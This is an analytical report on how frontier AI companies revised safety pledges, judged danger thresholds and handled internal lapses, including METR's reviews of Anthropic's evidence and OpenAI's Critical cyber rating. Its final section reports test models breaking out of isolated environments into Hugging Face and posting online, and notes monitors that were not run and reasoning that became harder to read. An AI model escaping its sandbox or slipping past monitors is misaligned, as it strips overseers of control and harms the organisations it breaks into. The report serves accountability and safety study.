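Meta's framework tied its critical risk threshold to rivals' models from the beginning. In the version published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached this threshold until it could reduce the risk. But a model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so it would not qualify if a competitor's model already offered the same help. The threshold could therefore rise whenever a rival released a dangerous model, without Meta revising its framework. Meta's later framework gives more detail on how the company identifies risks and includes provisions on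 loss of control over AI systems.

### The White House page on Anthropic's website

In March 2025 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website without announcing it. After TechCrunch reported the removal, Anthropic said that it remained committed to them, that its website still described the relevant work, and that it would add a section showing where that work matched the commitments.

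Anthropic hadn't changed its promises by the test for weakening, because taking down a web page doesn't permit a company to do anything new, but the removal did make the promises harder to check. The timing also looked suspicious, because Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI only weeks earlier. The page listing Anthropic's voluntary commitments, which the White House study praised, is a good remedy for this kind of confusion.

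### The argument that the early rules were guesses

Companies defend their revisions partly by pointing out how little anyone knew when they wrote the first frameworks. Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, supports this defense. The original policy had required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic came to think that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify stricter safeguards, so it changed the threshold to trigger further testing instead. It had also promised to test with enough of a safety margin that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale, but it later concluded that nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to set such a margin with confidence.

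In the same revision, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few ways. One set of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company deserves credit for reporting this, since outsiders probably couldn't have discovered it. But it also extended the deadline from three months to six. Its explanation, that the shorter interval had pushed teams into frequent, rushed testing, is plausible, but a critic could object that the company loosened a deadline it had missed.

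### The argument over pausing alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic relied mainly on a different argument, that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argued, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in an interview with TIME, saying the company had felt that halting its own training would not help anyone, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

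An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose three companies independently have a 1, 3 and 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 8.8 percent. If the safest company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.9 percent. But if the pause also makes the riskiest company slightly more reckless, raising its chance from 5 to 6 percent, the total returns to about 8.8 percent, which cancels the benefit of the pause.

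The case against one company pausing alone depends on how much a careful company improves the others' behaviour by staying in the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the effect is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies often became more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and considers the safety standards at this "top" still far too low to justify doing so. Neither essay offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

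Every company can also use the same reasoning. If each will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first. A shared limit would avoid that problem, and by late 2026 several company leaders were proposing one.

### The critics' case and the dates

Critics argue that a company was never bound by a promise if it revises that promise as soon as it becomes a constraint. In July 2026 the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* took the finding to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

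Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what the revised texts show. They permit a release in circumstances where the old ones required a halt, which is a serious change, but they don't show that companies plan to release unsafe systems.

The timing of Anthropic's changes mostly supports the critics. Anthropic changed the insider rule eight days before the security standard first applied to a model. It published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, two weeks after writing that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. However, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, and it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone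 would make the world less safe, had "not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic revised the promise shortly before the promise applied.

This kind of timing may be innocent, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to use it, which is also when it first becomes inconvenient. That explains the 2024 revision fairly well, since Anthropic could point to particular tests that hadn't worked. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft of version 3.0, gave a similar explanation for that version. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities.

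The explanation works less well for the promise to pause, because the promise was made on the grounds that the company should pause if the methods couldn't keep up. Competition was not new either, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and its policy had a footnote about them by 2024. The change was that rivals had not adopted equally strict rules and governments had not required them to. A company could fairly say that it had hoped for both, but it should then have made the promise conditional on them from the start, in the main text.

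The dates are less clear for OpenAI. Its models had reached "medium" for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked a release, but OpenAI had not announced a model that reached that level. Google DeepMind added its condition about other developers six days before the Paris summit, when many companies were publishing frameworks for the first time. It was not facing a public decision about halting a model.

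Promises to add safeguards have bound companies and changed what they build. Anthropic, for example, put its level 3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4, and version 3.0 of its framework commits it to maintain or improve them. But companies loosened their promises to stop before anyone could see whether they would keep them.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic chose on its own to delay its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it had more time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic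 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay counts against the idea that slowing down alone is never viable for a company. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One short delay can't show how a year-long one would affect the company, and Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but only Anthropic can tell when that condition has been met.

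The decision was also voluntary, whereas a pause under the old policy would have been mandatory. Nolan notes that critics of the AI industry's safety record had been pressuring Anthropic. If the company slowed down because of that pressure, it could speed up again when the pressure eases. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but they must rely on the company's word for when it would otherwise have started training one.

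At the same time, Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalize such steps over time. On 2 December, two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest version of its policy, so the wait was not yet part of the framework.

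## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been reached

The strictest rules in a safety framework apply only after the company that built a model concludes that the model has reached a threshold. The company usually decides this in four steps. Its staff and contractors test the model. Experts, most of them employees, judge what the results mean. Senior people, such as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then sign off. Finally, the company publishes its conclusion in a system card or risk report, with as much of the evidence as it chooses to include.

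Many of the tests can only rule a danger out. A model that fails simplified versions of a dangerous task almost certainly can't manage the real one, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because real projects are longer and messier than tests. After a high score, the company must either treat the threshold as reached or look for other evidence that it hasn't been, and Anthropic has done both, for different dangers.

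### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for them.

The most direct evidence came from an experiment in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The other group had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent. Anthropic calculated that the model had multiplied scores by 2.53, short of the 2.8 it had set as the threshold for level 3. Every participant's plan also had critical failures.

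But the 63 percent had a margin of error of 13 points, and 70 percent would have been enough to reach 2.8, so the experiment couldn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, multiplied scores by only 1.70, and Anthropic left it at level 2.

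This threshold decision went much as intended under the framework. The evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic chose the more demanding option. It has since required level 3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, without repeating the experiment each time. The protections have a more mixed record. Anthropic stopped prioritising offline monitoring of conversations for jailbreaks, a measure it had described in 2025, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It also later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

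### When models outgrow the tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The company worries about this ability because it could greatly speed up AI progress and upset the balance of power between countries. By then, most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement. As an early sign that the model could automate research and development, Anthropic asked whether it could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

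| Evidence in the February 2026 risk report | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613; a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold |
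| Pace of improvement across Anthropic's models | Roughly steady over the previous year, stated with low confidence |

The person who designed the test set the 0.6 cutoff by judgment. Once Opus 4.6 passed it, the test could no longer rule out that the model was as good as a researcher, but passing didn't prove that it was.

Results also depend on how testers set up the model. In one task, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. The threshold is a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. But *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for a later Anthropic model, gives a 190-fold speedup for Opus 4.6 on what appears to be the same task. The two figures probably come from different set-ups, in which case the set-up determined whether the same model passed the threshold.

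The later model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the best human performance on every task in the automated research suite. Anthropic concluded that it still couldn't replace research staff, especially senior ones, and credited its unusually fast progress to human researchers. The company was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model.

Outside evaluators have also come to rely more on judgment. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by METR researchers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that those capabilities "are getting harder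 to measure".

Expert judgment can be better evidence than a test. Someone who has worked with a model for weeks may notice that it loses track of what it's doing on long projects, which a test lasting a few hours wouldn't reveal. Anthropic's staff, for example, reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the "taste" of a good researcher. But outsiders can't check these opinions by rerunning them, as they could with a test if they had access to the model, and the staff were judging their own company's model.

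### The survey of sixteen employees

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on the staff survey when it rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that reasoning in spring 2026, using the survey questions and other unpublished material from Anthropic.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the sixteen respondents chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

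Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question as intended. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and in its published report it counted them among the sixteen who didn't believe the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate. The correct result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one person hadn't given a direct answer.

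Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, which could also have biased the result. An employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than to tick a box. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. If Anthropic had also asked some of the other eleven to explain their answers, it might have found people who had misread the question in a way that made their answers imply less risk.

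METR also complained that the survey's wording could have nudged staff towards the reassuring answer. The opening told them that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table containing the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted, too, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

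Two of METR's criticisms went beyond the survey. First, AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models ran every experiment and humans only chose the direction, progress might still be fast enough to be dangerous, so showing that full automation was out of reach didn't rule out that danger. Second, Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

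### Why "under 50 percent" is not "very low"

If all sixteen employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent, each would have chosen the lowest answer, which covered anything below 50 percent. They would have chosen the same answer if they had all put it at half a percent, so the survey results can't distinguish between the two cases.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the same point. How far the evidence should move someone depends on the ratio

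P(all sixteen choose the lowest answer | they believe 0.5%) ÷ P(all sixteen choose the lowest answer | they believe 40%).

If people answer honestly, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is also 1. Someone who was unsure between the two before the survey should be just as unsure afterwards.

Asking more people the same question wouldn't solve this. The employees were all estimating the chance of a single event, so sixteen estimates of 40 percent still average 40 percent. Multiplying the estimates would be wrong because that gives the chance of separate, independent events all happening, such as sixteen coins all landing heads (about 0.0015 percent).

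The first round of answers looks worse for Anthropic. If the five who did not choose the lowest answer meant at least 50 percent, the average was at least 5 × 50 ÷ 16, or about 16 percent, even if the other eleven all meant zero. After the follow-ups, fifteen answers were below 50 percent and one was unknown, so the average could have been anywhere from zero to about 53 percent. Anthropic may well be right that some of the five had misunderstood the threshold, but that range is still far too wide to support "very low".

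The risk of catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model has the dangerous ability multiplied by the chance that the ability leads to disaster. Replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating all of Anthropic's research, so the chance of the more dangerous ability should be lower than the survey figure, which helps Anthropic's case. But the company had no agreed estimate of the second factor and based its rating on the model's limited abilities. With invented figures of 40 percent for the ability and 5 percent for the ability leading to disaster, the risk is 2 percent, which few people would call very low for a catastrophe.

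METR proposed changes to the survey that would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let respondents give any percentage. It could also survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and report how long each person had used the model.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic had also given METR some useful private evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed the outside evidence to be confident.

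This agreement supports Anthropic's rating but doesn't fully vindicate its decision. A company has to judge a model before releasing it, while METR's review, which it sent to Anthropic in late April, could draw on months of public use. The same survey might have produced the same reassuring summary even if Opus 4.6 had been more capable than Anthropic thought.

Anthropic also handled this decision differently from the one on biological weapons in 2025, when it couldn't rule out a danger and added the safeguards. In 2026, its tests could no longer rule out a danger, but it relied on the opinions of its staff instead. Anthropic can reasonably defend this, because it knows far more about AI research than about making weapons, and its staff had specific reasons for thinking that the model fell short of the threshold. The company had also begun some of the work that crossing the threshold would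 require. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) had practised the kind of argument it expected to need for models above the research threshold, while concluding that Opus 4 was below it. Still, a company that relies on staff opinions when its tests are inconclusive should at least record those opinions precisely.

METR wrote a second version of its review to account for corrections it expected from Anthropic, including a clear statement about the missing answer. Outside review had a modest success here, because METR found an error in a published safety claim that readers couldn't have caught from the report alone. Anthropic had disclosed the missing answer only in private correspondence.

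### The August report and the factor of two

By August 2026 the question had changed from whether AI could replace a junior researcher to whether it had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's policy counts a model as highly capable at roughly that doubling, and this can trigger the company's duties to delay.

In its August report, Anthropic assessed its models as they stood on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. But on a composite of many benchmarks, it was only about a month's progress ahead. Mowshowitz suspects that the composite understates the abilities of a model built for internal work.

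Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version it kept private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

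The criticism is fair. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would probably take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off, when Anthropic thought its models might already have crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should come before serious danger. If the threshold was crossed, Anthropic should take the next stage more seriously, even if its existing models were safe enough.

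METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The benchmark data gave an estimate of 1.9, but changing one assumption about task difficulty could move it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

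The answer also depends on whether all progress counts towards the doubling or only the part due to AI. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it from 1 to 1.8, so Anthropic would have reached a factor of two by the first count but not by the second.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of what METR found, according to Brinsa. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other companies go faster.

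Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than METR's review, concluding from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra was writing in November, with evidence from as late as October, so this conclusion could be right even if the July models fell slightly short of the threshold.

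None of this shows that Anthropic broke a commitment. METR found it plausible but not certain that the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic's policy leaves that decision to Anthropic. But even evaluators with months of access to internal data couldn't say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. A threshold this hard to assess does little to bind a company, because the company can nearly always reasonably argue that it hasn't been reached.

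### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

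GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the model launched. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

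OpenAI paused Astra about a month before the launch because the model triggered its safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. A pause in early August fits the promise to halt development. Confirming that OpenAI fully kept the promise would require knowing when it first had good evidence of a Critical ability, how soon work stopped, and whether the new safeguards were ready before work resumed. The pause is good evidence that the threshold affected OpenAI's behaviour, but because those events took place inside the company, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI followed every step.

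The rating didn't stop the release, and the framework didn't require it to if the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive uses in cybersecurity and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

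Much therefore depends on whether those restrictions hold. One reason for concern, which InfoQ noted in the system card, is that observers became substantially less able to monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. A separate dispute concerns whether OpenAI owed the public further ratings under a second framework that it wrote for California's SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company is confident it complied.

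Astra's rating was easier to establish than anything about automated research. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so the test could no longer measure the limits of its hacking ability. But the experts didn't need a higher score once they had a working attack on a real browser. One clear success can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one requires confidence that nobody has missed a better way to elicit it. Companies can therefore be more certain in reporting that a model has reached a threshold than in reporting that it hasn't.

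### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind deals with some of this uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks, but not the dangerous level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on protections.

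This approach lets Google act without first agreeing that its model is dangerous. It also gives outsiders a public statement they can use to ask what the company did after the alert and whether later models crossed the next threshold. But Google still ran the tests, set both thresholds and judged the results. Its promise to speed up work on protections is also hard to check without knowing how fast that work was going before.

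### Whether to take thresholds literally

Mowshowitz argues in his review of the August report that the leading companies take their thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold, or find another way round it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good decisions about what to release, but he still wants them to honour thresholds they have come to think are mistaken, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count.

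The best argument against Mowshowitz's view is that a badly set threshold can do harm. A company that stopped for every false alarm would lose time and money, and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants the bar for loosening them to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

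The August report contains a case that fits his prediction. Anthropic had changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but under the old wording Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that its models were still below the threshold.

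## Promises about internal conduct and what came out later

Companies publish very little about their day-to-day conduct compared with their decisions about thresholds: how much computing power their safety researchers get, how much time they get to test a model, whether announced safeguards are running, and whether staff can object without losing their jobs. Outsiders learn of failures in these areas only when an employee, a journalist, a victim or the company itself tells them.

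| Case | Promise or expectation | Time until the public knew | Who revealed it | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | 20 percent of its secured computing power for one safety effort | About ten months | Anonymous insiders, through Fortune | No reply to Fortune |
| GPT-4o testing | Safety tests before release | About two months | Employees, through The Washington Post | It had not cut corners |
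| OpenAI's exit agreements | No specific promise | Unknown | Vox | Its chief executive was "embarrassed" and promised new terms |
| Anthropic's contractor traffic | Filters against help with biological weapons | Fifteen months from the start of the gap | Anthropic | It found no clear misuse and corrected an earlier risk rating |
| OpenAI's test models | Tests isolated from the internet | About eight weeks from the first internal signs | Hugging Face reported a break-in, then OpenAI named its own models as the cause | It called the incident a "warning shot" and extended its monitoring |
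| Anthropic's test models | Tests without internet access | About three months | Anthropic | It had relied too heavily on one layer of defence |

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The following May, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never come close to receiving that much. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including spare capacity between quarterly budgets. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, had resigned and written publicly that the team was sometimes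 "struggling for compute".

The pledge's wording makes it hard to tell how far OpenAI fell short. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until a large final instalment.

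Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and later had 300. If the promise meant 20 percent a year, the team should have received 20 units annually, or 6.7 percent of the later total. If it meant 5 percent a year, the team should have received 5 units, or 1.7 percent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute. Without knowing the total compute that percentage is based on, an outsider can't rule out that OpenAI was on schedule under the 5 percent reading.

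OpenAI could also argue that the pledge still applied after the team ended. Its announcement, as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), dedicated the compute "to this effort", and the four years don't end until July 2027. But a company that meant to reach 20 percent under any reading of the pledge had little reason to keep refusing the team chips. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the shortage began before OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, but they all agreed that the team was far short of 20 percent. The report that OpenAI broke its promise is well supported, but proving it would require OpenAI's own compute records, and the company didn't answer Kahn's questions.

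### Rushed tests and exit agreements

OpenAI had promised at the White House to test its models before release, and it did test GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. Two months later, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts could be true, because the promise set no minimum time for testing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI*, some staff later complained that the company had released another model, o1, too early.

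A week of testing may be enough for a model that differs little from the last one, but far too short for one with new abilities. If system cards said when each set of tests began and ended, and when the company set its launch date, readers could at least see how much time the testers had. Publishing those dates would not reveal any trade secrets.

Employees also had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that this clause existed. They would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign, and OpenAI could take it back if they broke the agreement. Kahn's sources on the compute pledge stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

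After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been unaware of the equity provision and the company had never enforced it. He promised to change the paperwork. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of those former employees, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". The promise to release people was much easier to check than the compute pledge, since every former employee would know whether OpenAI had released them.

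### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned level 3 protections against misuse of its models. Smaller AI systems called classifiers would screen questions and answers and block dangerous material as it appeared. Anthropic might adjust the safeguards for some partners, but only after checking that each was trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose.

Anthropic turned these protections on in May 2025. But from then until April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 risk report. The vendors that employed these people vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated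 attackers it worries about. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logs, so Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

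Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reassuring about any single conversation, but the figures work out to an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, so a contractor could in principle have asked for help in small pieces over many months. A search for harmful content might miss questions that seem harmless by themselves.

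Anthropic had called its 2024 description "non-binding", so it is hard to say that the company broke a promise by departing from it. The effect on its published risk ratings is clearer. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with known biological and chemical weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It has since revised the rating to "low". Nobody outside the company could have found the error, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

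### Test models that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their hacking ability, so safety depended on keeping the models off the internet.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", but that its models had got out and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a less flattering account of the company's handling of the warning signs. An internal team had seen a model reach the internet against the rules in late May. OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity on 5 July, but the leaders in charge didn't understand how significant those signs were, and testing resumed.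 The break-in at Hugging Face began around 11 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

OpenAI had automated monitors that might have prevented the break-in. It used them to read its models' written reasoning during much of their training and most internal programming work, but didn't run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever it tests its more capable models with access to software tools.

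OpenAI kept one promise it made during the crisis. In July it said that it would publish a technical report within weeks, and that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, would publish their own findings. All of this appeared on 26 August. Some members of Congress wanted more, and Representative Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

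It is also unclear how complete OpenAI's account was. On 28 July the company said it had found no other activity of the same severity or scale. Senator Blumenthal (2026) later wrote to Altman that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because posting on an abandoned website is less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI had disclosed that its models used various public web services. But the July statement gave readers little reason to expect so much activity.

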